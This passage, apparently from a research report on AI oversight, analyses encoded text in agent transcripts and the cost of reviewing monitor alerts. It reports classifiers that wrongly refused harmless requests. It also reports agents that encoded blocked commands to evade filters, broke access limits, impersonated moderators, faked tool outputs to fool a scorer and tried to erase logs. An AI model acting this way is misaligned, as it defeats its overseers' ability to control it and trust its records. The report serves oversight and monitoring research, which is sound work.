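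The first version withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it was far too cautious for ordinary use and would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then expanded the list of harmless topics, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. These changes cut wrongful refusals to about 1.74% with the original range of topics, which covered several kinds of weapon. A version limited to chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. It blocked 95% of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone, and required 23.7% more computing.

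Wrongful refusals were much more common on difficult material. The chemical-weapons version of the classifier flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set, but 26% in a harder, graduate-level set. Among classifiers that caught the same share of attacks, larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the mistakes came partly from not understanding the chemistry. Encoded text is an extreme case of the same problem, because the classifier may understand none of it.

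### Reading the request and the reply together

Attackers exploited a weakness in the output classifier by persuading the model to disguise its replies so that they made sense only alongside the request, for example by using innocent names for dangerous things. Unlike Base64, such disguises cannot be decoded from the reply alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each reply in the context of the conversation, including any code the user explained earlier.

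It needed 50% more computing than the old pair, so the researchers added a first stage that uses less computing. In the final design, a probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier. In the table, a breach is serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

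| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious breaches per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in breaches is much less certain than the saving in computing, because there were so few breaches. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding only two could easily be luck. The final system had one breach in about 198,000 attempts.

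Out of every 10,000 requests, the final system's probe passes about 550 to the classifier, and the system refuses about five. The probe can flag requests on weak evidence because a flag only leads to a second check. The classifier is also less likely to repeat the probe's mistakes than a detector similar to the probe would be, since on a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other.

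Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that added computing fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%, and refusals of harmless requests from 0.38% to 0.05%. The second comparison is generous because the rebuilt version of the old system in the table refused only 0.073% of live traffic. On that basis, refusals fell by about a third, not the 87% that Anthropic reports. The 0.05% also includes every refused request, some of which presumably warranted refusal.

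These averages don't show how the system treats harmless encoded text, which is probably a tiny part of the traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 involved a harmless cipher, refusing every such conversation would add only 0.01 percentage points to the refusal rate.

Disguise also makes the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. This fits the experiments in which models reasoned less well in ciphers. But the difference between the two is worrying, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

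### Harmless encoded text as a control

Many tests of encoded jailbreaks use only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything encoded would get a perfect score. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), four very different models scored within 0.08 of each other on encoded harmful requests, but their scores on harmless ones were spread over two-thirds of the range. Some of the apparent safety came from refusing encoded requests even when they were harmless.

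*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a filter that blocked 25% of a set of encoded harmful requests and 44% of harmless plain-text requests with the same surrounding instructions. Comparing the two groups gives a block a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which makes it slight evidence that a request was harmless rather than an encoded attack. Without the harmless group, the researchers could have taken the 25% as a sign that the filter was decoding some of the attacks. They recommend reporting a filter's result on encoded attacks only if it blocks them more often than harmless text with the same surrounding instructions.

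Detectors that use a model's activations seem more promising. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), probes on these activations detected harmful enciphered content with over 99% accuracy, including in ciphers absent from their training data. Their false positive rates were low to moderate. These probes looked for harm, which is closer to what an overseer wants to know than the signs of encoding targeted by Revankar and colleagues' probe. The result also suggests that a detector can work on a cipher it wasn't trained on, as long as the model it monitors has learned that cipher.

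### Telling a user's, a document's and a model's encoding apart

An overseer can usually find where an encoding came from by reading back from the first encoded string the model wrote. The user is the likely source if an earlier message from them contains encoded text, explains a code or asks for one. If no user message does this but a web page, file or email the model opened does, the likely source is that document. The model itself becomes the main suspect only when nothing it had read explains the encoding.

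Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three web pages, and the agent writes its notes on the third in base64. If that page contains an instruction to use base64, the instruction is probably the cause, unless the agent was already writing base64 before it opened the page. The presence of base64 on the page before it appears in the notes does not prove that the page caused it, because many pages contain base64 images that do not influence what an agent writes. The overseer should also decode the strings and check whether the agent was copying the page, following instructions on it or writing something new.

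When the user introduced the encoding, the overseer should decode the request and judge it as if it had been written in plain English. A harmful request may justify reviewing the user's account. If the model answered a harmful request, the developer has a gap in its safety training to fix, but no evidence that the model was hiding anything. A harmless request needs no action, except perhaps correcting a filter that blocked it.

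If the encoding came from a document, the user may well be the victim. The overseer needs to find out what the model did after reading the document and whether any private data left the system, then warn the user and look for other sessions that opened the same document. In August 2026, *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, 2026) and *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reported that encrypted instructions in web pages could get past scanners that read only the static text, and that the AI model then decrypted them itself.

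Blocking every document that contains encoded text would be impractical. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a scanner for the instruction files that coding agents load. The scanner wrongly flagged about 17 of 1,500 harmless files, and around 13 of those flags were lower-severity warnings about base64 in code examples and technical documentation. Only about three of the 17 flags were severe enough to block the file. Because a scanner may also miss what a document says, the overseer should watch what the agent does after reading it.

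If the model introduced the encoding, the overseer has to work out whether the cause was a tool's format, habit, a filter or an attempt to hide something, as with the agents that encoded commands during real work in 2026. The overseer may need to do the same even when a user asked for the encoding. For example, if a user requests a poem in Rot13 and the reply also contains a password, the request doesn't explain why the password is there.

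Before blaming the model for encoded text, the overseer should check for influences that the transcript leaves out. The company running the agent may have given it standing instructions, the agent may have picked up a convention from notes left by an earlier run, or a customer's fine-tuning may have taught the model a code. In each case, the encoding would look spontaneous to someone who had only the transcript.

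## Encoding by agents at work in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents encoded text during real work or company tests although no user had asked them to. Most of the agents, and perhaps all, were OpenAI's. Because the agents chose the encoding themselves, these cases are better evidence about spontaneous encoding than jailbreaks are. But they are harder to interpret than experiments, since nobody designed them to separate one motive from another. In some cases, investigators have only the text the agents left behind and none of their reasoning.

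### A coding agent and a blocked command

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring almost all the work of its internal coding agents and listed some of the misbehaviour it had found. In one episode, after a block stopped an agent's command, the agent encoded it in base64. OpenAI described such behaviour as circumventing monitors, which does not make clear whether the agent was avoiding a filter or an overseer.

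If the agent tried the plain command before encoding it, that order suggests the encoding was meant to get past a filter, because anyone reading the whole transcript could see the plain command.

OpenAI's main transcript monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, saw everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Encoding text in Base64 would probably not have hidden it from this monitor, since even the smaller GPT-5.4-mini can decode short Base64 strings.

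OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal, especially when the request inadvertently encouraged it. It had seen no sign of goals beyond the task and no real cases of sabotage or scheming. Filter evasion is therefore the best explanation, though it may still be serious, depending on what the block was meant to prevent.

That explanation relies partly on the monitor, and some readers objected that a model that began to scheme might not report models like itself. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company runs several monitors over each transcript, including older models. The monitor had also flagged everything employees reported independently. But employees are most likely to notice clumsy misbehaviour, so this is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an agent that hides things well.

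Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026) reports a similar case from a simulation. A malicious user asked two agents to publish a password, and a data-leak filter blocked the post. Most runs ended there, but in some the agents disguised the password without being asked to, usually with simple rewording or encoding and rarely with steganography.

### Files on the message board

The agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face produced far more encoded text. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that were supposed to be isolated began asking each other for help. They created directories on an internal server that supplied software packages and used the directory names as messages.

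About 87% of the 1,200,597 entries that METR examined were pieces of files, generally in base64. But those pieces made up only 5,855 files, and the agents also sent roughly 63,000 messages in readable shorthand. Counting each file once, about nine in ten of the items the agents sent each other were not encoded.

METR recovered 4,489 of the files by putting the pieces in order, decoding them and checking that the result was a valid file. Most turned out to be compressed archives:

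| Contents once decoded | Recovered files |
|---|---|
| Compressed data | 3,706 |
| Programs in Python, JavaScript or shell script | 422 |
| Structured data or plain text | 285 |
| Files encrypted with a password | 28 |
| Other | 48 |

Compression had a practical use, because directory names have a limited length and a smaller file fits into fewer of them. When the agent that started the board decided to hand its work to a successor with a larger budget, it wrote, "We should share full notes compressed." Anyone who obtained all the pieces could reverse both steps without a key.

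Broken transfers are a much better explanation for the other 1,366 files than a cipher, though a cipher is possible in theory. At least 1,167 of them still showed signs of an ordinary format, most often a common compressed archive format. They were also longer, averaging 314 entries compared with 138 for the recovered files, so they had more pieces that could go missing. A compressed file with one piece missing may be impossible to unpack fully.

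Any agent that could reach the server could read the files, and so could OpenAI, which copied the board on 20 July. However, METR ran or inspected only a few of the files it recovered. Even though the files could be decoded, some could have been harmful or contained a further hidden message.

Some of them were certainly part of the misconduct. The most important post on the board, by METR's measure, was a bundle of code for planting altered software on the server.

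An encoding that an agent chooses for convenience can also bypass a filter. In one case, a scanner rejected an agent's plain-text credential after letting its earlier compressed files through. If the agent had then kept compressing files to get past the scanner, the encoded strings would have looked the same as before. An overseer would have needed the agent's reasoning, or the record of the rejected attempt, to tell that its purpose had changed.

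### Messages that only looked like code

The first message intended for other agents on the main board was:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

This is the agent's request for ideas, and it is not encoded, though it looks cryptic. "PHASEONE" comes from the name of the program the agent had to attack, and "ARV010841" identifies the bug it was supposed to use. "No consumer" means that no other part of the program used the output of the faulty code, so the bug could not reveal the flag.

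The tool that agents normally used to read the server listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so messages beginning with "zz" appeared at the top, where they were easier to find. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. METR found many of the messages hard to follow, but other agents often seemed to understand them at once. The agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, so they already had much of the context.

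Other conventions that might look secretive also had practical purposes. Some agents set up personal inboxes, but these were ordinary directories that any other agent could open. One agent said it set up its inbox because the main list had grown to 14 megabytes.

On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. At least 19 agents published keys for checking signatures, and together they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. Each signature was a random-looking string of 86 characters, which many detectors would flag as encoded text. But it followed a message that anyone could read, and was meant to prove who had written it. Simmons showed that signatures can also carry a hidden message, but METR reports no sign of that here.

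The main objection to treating these readable messages as evidence of openness is that the agents may have thought no human would see them. One agent, on discovering the board, called it "a covert mailbox among agents." An agent that believes a channel is private has no reason to use a cipher there, even if it might use one when it expects a person to read its messages.

The board was not very private in practice. It was on OpenAI's own server, where traffic from agents had already caused an outage on 4 July that led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced that version of the server, wiping an earlier board, before the agents in METR's study began their runs, so those agents may have known nothing about these events. Their plain language therefore shows that they were not using base64 to keep secrets from each other's overseers, but it does not show that they would have welcomed a human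 reader.

### Text that really was encrypted

The 28 password-encrypted files are in a format produced by OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. METR counts them as recovered because it could remove the outer encoding, but a reader would still need the password to read the contents. METR lists the files without discussing them.

Encrypted files make up about 0.6% of the recovered files. An agent might have been passing on a file that someone else had encrypted, protecting a credential on a board where any agent could read anything, or keeping the contents from people. The transcript of the agent that posted the file is the best place to look for the reason, since it may include the encryption command and possibly the password.

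Such a search would often be feasible. METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages and found the exact action that produced each of 93. For six others, it found the agent that was probably or clearly responsible but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing.

Outside researchers found more encryption in the traces of the attack on Hugging Face's public repositories. One of the attackers' programs received readable, signed commands and posted encrypted results that only someone with the private key could read. Other results were in plain text. A script, probably an earlier one, removed a token from its output, perhaps so that automatic security checks would not find and cancel the token.

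This is clearer evidence of an attempt to hide content than anything in base64. The encryption may have been meant to keep out Hugging Face's staff, its scanners, other attackers or anyone else browsing a public repository, and the surviving code does not show which. Hugging Face was the agents' victim, not their overseer, and OpenAI could still have read the commands in the agents' transcripts. The agents had labelled many of their scripts "c2", a standard abbreviation for the "command and control" of hacked machines, which would be an odd choice for an attacker trying to avoid attention.

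### False records without a cipher

The most direct deception in the incident involved ordinary text. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags but expected the automated scorer to check how they got them, so they looked for ways to fake a legitimate capture.

The first widely shared method, on 9 July, put invented text before a command's real output. By 11 July agents could suppress the real output, and a few hours later they could make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have paused and printed "REAL", but it returned immediately with the output "SPOOFTEST".

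At least 96 transcripts (7%) contained falsified tool calls, and METR expects that it missed some. The cases it found were all small, obvious tests. A perfect falsification might leave no trace, but METR argues that there is a large gap between that and these tests. If agents had got that far, some of the steps in between should have been visible.

A search for encoded strings in the falsified output would have found nothing, because "SPOOFTEST" is as easy to read as "REAL". But the encoded files might have revealed the deception. Agents shared the falsification tools on the board as bundles of files, one of them in 21 parts with safety notes. An overseer who decoded and read these would have learned what to look for in the transcripts. The agents also discussed the purpose in readable messages. One asked, "CAN_THIS_FAKE_FLAG_TOOL_OUTPUT", and the agent that had shared the method replied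 that it could.

Agents also tried to keep evidence out of their transcripts. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript showed that it had seen its flag by an illegitimate route, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags. An agent that followed this advice could use the board's other discoveries without the flag appearing in its transcript. Poisoned agents tried to delete or edit their logs, though many realised that the copies they could reach were probably not the ones a scorer would use. METR saw none of them succeed in changing the real transcript.

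All this was meant to deceive a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI had no check on how agents obtained the flag, so submitting the calculated flag would have been enough.

There is much less evidence that agents meant to deceive people rather than the scorer. Apart from the false descriptions of malicious changes at Hugging Face, METR's strongest examples include an agent that chose, from the stolen credentials available to it, one belonging to a well-established account because a data request made from that account was more likely to be approved.

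Only one of these examples involved base64. An agent considered loading some code in a different way, possibly by decoding it from base64, because this would be "less suspicious". The AI agent that analysed the transcript for METR concluded that the concern was a web service that rejected malicious-looking content. If so, this was another case of filter evasion rather than an attempt to mislead a human reviewer. The conclusion is plausible, though METR had found that its analysis agents sometimes judged the agents they reviewed too charitably.

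OpenAI researchers were also running monitors designed to find severe deception, and told METR that these had not yet turned up anything notable.

### Readable posts on a public wiki

Another group of agents left messages on the public web between May and July. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026) collects about 18,000 of their posts. Most of the activity was on a little-used German-language wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the researchers believe they were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

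These agents had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking things up online. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds for a later question. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their network restrictions.

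The posts were public and readable, and the agents had good reason to know that a person was reading them. On 19 June, one agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. It made an equally readable backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ", so that the administrator would reach it last.

That is useful evidence because the agents on OpenAI's internal server may never have thought about a human reader. But it is limited because the administrator had no authority over the agents and may have mattered to them only as someone who deleted pages. collusion.wiki also reports that agents impersonated the site's moderators, which can deceive people without encoding.

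The researchers could see what the agents posted but not why they posted it. OpenAI has the agents' chains of thought, which might show whether any agent worried about being discovered by the company. Visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI began on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, except for some edits on 1 and 2 July. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found the wiki and probably intervened.

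### Messages stored in web addresses

Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes about 1,000 further messages, probably from the same group as the wiki posts. Each was a web address containing a block of base64. The addresses led to public services that programmers use for testing, which decode the text in an address and return it as a page. The services did not store the messages, because each address contained its whole message.

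An agent that was allowed only to read the web might use base64 because a service required it. The agent could create a page on the service, without an account or write permission, by composing an address that contained the page's text in base64.

The messages' contents also suggest storage. They contain links and data but little explicit conversation, so Zenity Labs thinks the agents used the addresses to keep links and results that they were sharing. Most messages consist of one link and a short label. Some list several ways to reach the same data, a smaller number give an answer directly, and others are just tests. Agents had as little as 65 seconds to answer a question, so opening a page that another agent had prepared could have saved time.

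Base64 also hid the names of websites from filters that searched for them as plain text. Many messages sent requests through a chain of other public services, so the agent's restricted environment never contacted the final website directly. Zenity Labs infers that the agents were getting around blocks and limits on automated traffic. That fits with the wiki posts, where agents openly exchanged ways around the same kind of restriction.

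It is harder to tell whether the agents chose base64 for this purpose or merely benefited from it. On the wiki, which accepted ordinary text, they began by posting unencoded lists of links. If the same group wrote both sets of messages, the difference probably came from the channel.

Some messages replaced the final address with a shortened link, or put one encoded address inside another. Zenity Labs classes both as hiding the target. Some of these messages may have an innocent explanation, since base64 lengthens an address and a shortened link saves space. Without the agents' reasoning, neither explanation can be ruled out.

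Anyone who had the full address could decode the message. Search engines that track links between websites had recorded many of the addresses, and each address contained the whole message, so the researchers could decode these messages months later. The services had never stored the messages, so there was no stored copy to delete, unlike a page on the wiki, which its administrator could delete.

The connection to the wiki is likely but not certain. Most of the messages share destinations or identifiers with the wiki activity, and the labels have a similar style. About a third concern subjects absent from the original wiki report, such as a private school in Srinagar and a cycle race in South Africa. A few dozen are tests that contain no indication of who wrote them.

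### How the cases compare

The table treats concealment from people separately from filter evasion. "Not shown" means that the available evidence does not establish it. In the web cases, that evidence does not include the agents' reasoning.

| Case | What the agents encoded | What the encoding did | Who could read it | Concealment from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding agent | A blocked command | Disguised the command from a filter | OpenAI's monitor and reviewers | Not shown |
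| Files on the message board | Programs, notes and data | Fitted files into directory names | Agents and staff with access to the server | Not shown |
| Messages on the board | Nothing, apart from added signatures | Signatures proved who wrote a message | The same readers, given enough context | Not shown |
| Password-protected files on the board | Unknown contents | Kept out readers without the password | Anyone with the password | Possible, but unexplained |
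| Results of the Hugging Face attack | Some output from hacked machines | Kept out readers without the private key | Whoever held the key | Hidden from outsiders; intended target unclear |
| False tool records | Nothing | No encoding involved | Anyone with the transcript, though the record was false | Intent to deceive a scorer shown, but not people |
| Posts on the wiki | Nothing | No encoding involved | The public | Not shown, though agents impersonated moderators |
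| Messages in web addresses | Links and results | Stored pages in links and hid website names from filters | Anyone with the full address | Not shown |
| Irregular's simulation | A password | Disguised the password from a data-leak filter | Anyone who recognised the method | Not shown; the user had asked for the leak |

The evidence is much stronger for some of these rows than for others. For the message board, METR had raw reasoning, actions and a separate copy of the messages, so it could check one record against another. Outsiders studying the web-lookup agents had only what remained online. An agent could have written about hiding from OpenAI in reasoning that no outsider has seen, so "Not shown" is less informative for the web addresses than for the board.

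The table may also omit some incidents because of how people found the others. After the wiki report came out, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consisted of only a few posts, and much of the activity had not been independently confirmed.

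A search for repeated phrases finds agents that write in plain text, while Zenity Labs could find only chains that began with an encoded address. It never found the pages that originally linked to those addresses, and suspects that they are on undiscovered message boards. Both methods would probably miss agents that used a private cipher or left their messages somewhere search engines do not index.

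The companies running the agents could fill some of these gaps. Axios reported that most of the newly found sites had not been traced to any company, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki while promising a framework for disclosing similar events. For the messages in web addresses, the most useful disclosure would be the reasoning just before an agent first used base64. If the agent mentioned the format that the service required, or a blocked website, the case would look much like the others. If it mentioned keeping the messages from OpenAI's staff, this would be the first of these cases in which agents clearly used an encoding to hide something from their overseers.

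## What false alarms cost when agent transcripts are reviewed

To learn why an agent encoded something, somebody has to read what led up to it in the transcript. Most of the transcripts that a monitor flags will be false alarms, so reviewers will read many of them for each real case they find. How many are worth reading depends on how reliable the monitor is, how long a transcript takes to read and how much harm an undetected case would do.

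### OpenAI's monitor and its alerts

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about how they review their internal agents' work after the fact. Of the two, only OpenAI has public figures for volume. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that by March 2026 the company had run its system for five months on tens of millions of coding runs. The system looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with company rules. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, and so after the agent has acted, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff to suspicious cases.

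About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. These alerts occurred in at most one in 20,000 runs, or about seven times a day. At 20 minutes each, reviewers could read all 1,000 conversations in roughly 330 hours. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level.

The load is this light because OpenAI sends people only the more serious flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the scale in use by September, which runs from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling a monitor, or using obfuscation to get round a security control. Level 4 covers behaviour that looks like part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, every level 4 alert has been a false positive, as one would expect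 with behaviour so rare.

The card also shows how quickly the work grows at lower levels. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks, had two models redo the final turn of each, and ran the monitor on the results:

| Monitor's grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Time to review Astra's flags, at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) | 11 hours |
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks | about 2,500 hours |

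OpenAI widened its monitoring after the summer's incidents. Its monitors had not been running on the evaluations in which agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. A fair test would also count the improved monitor's false alarms on ordinary evaluations.

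OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring is now compulsory for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A similar system covers customers' tool-using work with Astra, "with significant compute cost". The most severe internal alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

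### What monitors catch and miss

None of this shows how much the monitor misses, and Tarre reports that OpenAI cannot yet measure that with confidence on real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real work in several respects. GovAI notes that Anthropic gives the share of synthetic attacks that its monitors flag, but not the share that reaches a person after later filters discard some. It recommends that companies publish the second figure.

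Researchers can measure misses on transcripts that people have labelled. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts on software and research tasks. It includes 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking and about 1,500 runs in which researchers had told the model to underperform or sabotage its task (sandbagging). METR tested simple monitors, each a prompted language model. At a false positive rate of 5%, measured on runs that people had checked and found benign, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

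METR chose a 5% false alarm rate because its researchers could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. The same rate would be unworkable on a developer's daily traffic. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of which involve concealment, a monitor with these error rates would catch 87 cases and flag about 50,000 transcripts that involve none. Reviewing those false alarms would take about 16,700 hours.

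Some of the missed cases were surprisingly obvious. One agent, asked to speed up a program, altered the scoring software's clock to make the program seem 1,000 times faster. The change was labelled a "performance trick" in a code comment. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated the run 0 out of 10 for suspicion and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

METR also had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer, full of digressions or a mixture of languages. The monitors did about as well as before, but they could still read the agents' actions, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would do against an agent that enciphers its commands. Removing the reasoning altogether also made little difference to detecting reward hacking, though it made sandbagging harder to detect.

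The 78% figure for sandbagging is probably too optimistic for real cases. METR found no severe unprompted examples, and the prompted ones were often obvious. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform when told to without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging.

Other tests suggest that error rates depend heavily on the material. In *SHADE-Arena*, which hides harmful side tasks in realistic agent work, the best monitor had an AUC of 0.87. Monitors sometimes accepted a clearly false story that justified an attack, and sometimes overreacted to small mistakes in innocent runs. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* describes a monitor whose AUC fell from 0.993 in training to 0.939 on a new set of transcripts. A threshold set on one kind of work may also not suit another. The 5% rate in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) comes from innocent runs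 of six software tasks, and innocent work of another kind could set off far more alarms.

A second review removes many false alarms. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a language model extracted 29,896 apparent cases of misalignment from real coding sessions, and a second pass, also by a model, kept 53.9% of them. The first pass had repeatedly flagged behaviour as misaligned though the developer had not objected, and had attributed failures to agents when the log lacked the files or tool calls needed to judge. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents, blind review rejected all 31 of an automatic checker's raw findings.

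### What the July investigation cost

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a rare source of figures on the cost of reading transcripts closely. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free model credits on some 1,300 transcripts. That is around $300 per transcript, although some of the credits were used to analyse the message board.

People could not have read the transcripts themselves. A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of steady reading, so reading just the first million tokens of each transcript would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. Using models to read them also took a lot of capacity, and OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

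Despite the spending, the review was unreliable. A classifier run over every transcript found the 96 with falsified tool calls, but METR later found several cases it had missed, including one by the agent that founded the message board. METR suspects the classifier missed these cases because much of the falsification happened in background processes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people then had to check.

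The investigators also could not assume that the records were accurate. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its monitors use. But METR found false tool outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different log.

### When a flag is worth reviewing

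A review is worth doing when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

```
review when   p × H > C

p = probability of concealment, given the flag
H = harm that the review would avert if there is concealment
C = cost of the review
```

Suppose that a reviewer costs $90 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each flag, so that C is $30. The two monitors in the earlier worked example, one flagging all encoding and the other only encoding that the task does not explain, then compare as follows:

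| | Any encoding | Encoding the task does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 20,018 | 210 |
| Review time | about 6,700 hours | 70 hours |
| Review time per true case | about 330 hours | 7 hours |
| Harm averted per case at which review breaks even | about $30,000 | about $630 |

The first column overstates the value of the broad monitor, because the narrow monitor would have found half of its 20 true cases anyway. Switching to the broad monitor adds 19,808 flags but only 10 true cases, so each extra case costs about $59,000. An overseer deciding how far to lower a threshold should look at what the extra flags add rather than at the average across all flags.

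H is easy to overestimate because it counts only the harm that a review can still prevent. If an agent has already sent out a password when the alert arrives, a review may prevent little. H also shrinks if reviewers may miss true cases. If they recognise only half of them, the break-even figures double. A reviewer can read perhaps 5,000 words in 20 minutes, so for a longer transcript C stays at $30 only if the flag points to the right passage.

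Reviewers' hours are limited, so overseers may not be able to review every flag, even if a scheming AI might do enough harm to make each one worth reviewing. A very large H also applies to other warning signs, which compete with encoding for those hours. Overseers should therefore start with the flags that have the highest p × H per hour of work. For example, they would review a base64 string from an agent with access to production passwords before the same string from an agent that formats spreadsheets.

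Stopping the agent needs a stricter test than reading its transcript, because a false alarm then interrupts legitimate work:

```
stop when   p × H > (1 − p) × F

F = cost of stopping an innocent agent
```

The narrow monitor flags 20 innocent transcripts for every true case. If stopping an innocent run costs $2,000, stopping at every flag makes sense only if it prevents more than $40,000 of harm per true case. OpenAI's rule of pausing when doubt remains after 30 minutes fits this reasoning, since it applies only to the most severe alerts and gives staff time to raise or lower p first.

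### Costs besides reviewers' time

People who see mostly false alarms may stop reading carefully. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors that approve or hold back an agent's commands before they run, calls this approval fatigue. It recommends two settings instead of a single best one: a cheap setting that still catches most violations, and another that catches as many as possible before false alarms far outnumber true ones. In the worked example, fatigue could cancel the broad monitor's entire benefit. If reviewers facing 20,018 flags notice only half of the true cases, they find 10, as many as attentive reviewers would find among 210 flags.

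Even a correct alarm is useless if nobody acts on it. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. OpenAI's responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were using an internal server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not blame fatigue in its account, but hacking tests produce suspicious activity by design, which may have made a real warning look routine.

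Automatic blocking also interferes with legitimate work, as Anthropic's early classifiers did when they wrongly refused requests. Classifiers meant to prevent hacking at first hindered METR's analysis of the attack. OpenAI then gave METR's investigators access to a model without those classifiers, and METR calls that access crucial to the work.

False alarms also reduce privacy. OpenAI's monitor scans whole conversations, but people see only the ones it flags, so each false alarm exposes an innocent conversation to a human reviewer. The broad monitor in the example would expose 19,998 innocent conversations, and the narrow one about 200. Encoded passages may be especially sensitive because they often contain email attachments, images or access tokens. The loss of privacy matters more now that similar monitoring covers OpenAI's customers.

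Finally, a reviewer may blame the wrong party. *Misalignment classifiers* argues that a transcript alone does not establish intent, since the same wrong answer could be deception by one agent and a mistake by another. A user may lose an account over an encoding that a web page introduced, and a developer may train a model against a harmless habit. Tarre reports that when an agent disguised its actions after an "Access is denied" error, OpenAI's own instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Rewriting those instructions made such incidents rarer but did not end them. Reviewers can limit this error by recording what they saw, such as "unexplained encoding", and using "concealment" only when there is evidence of a motive.

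### A cheap order for the checks

Most flags on encoded text do not need a person at all. An overseer can run four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Decode the string with a program, which takes a fraction of a second, somewhere that nothing can execute the result. If the content is a stolen password or attack code, a person should look immediately, whatever the agent's explanation.
2. Compare the content with the task and with the format that the tool accepts. A language model can do this in seconds, provided it has the tool's documentation. Without it, the model may repeat the mistake of blaming an agent for something the log does not show.
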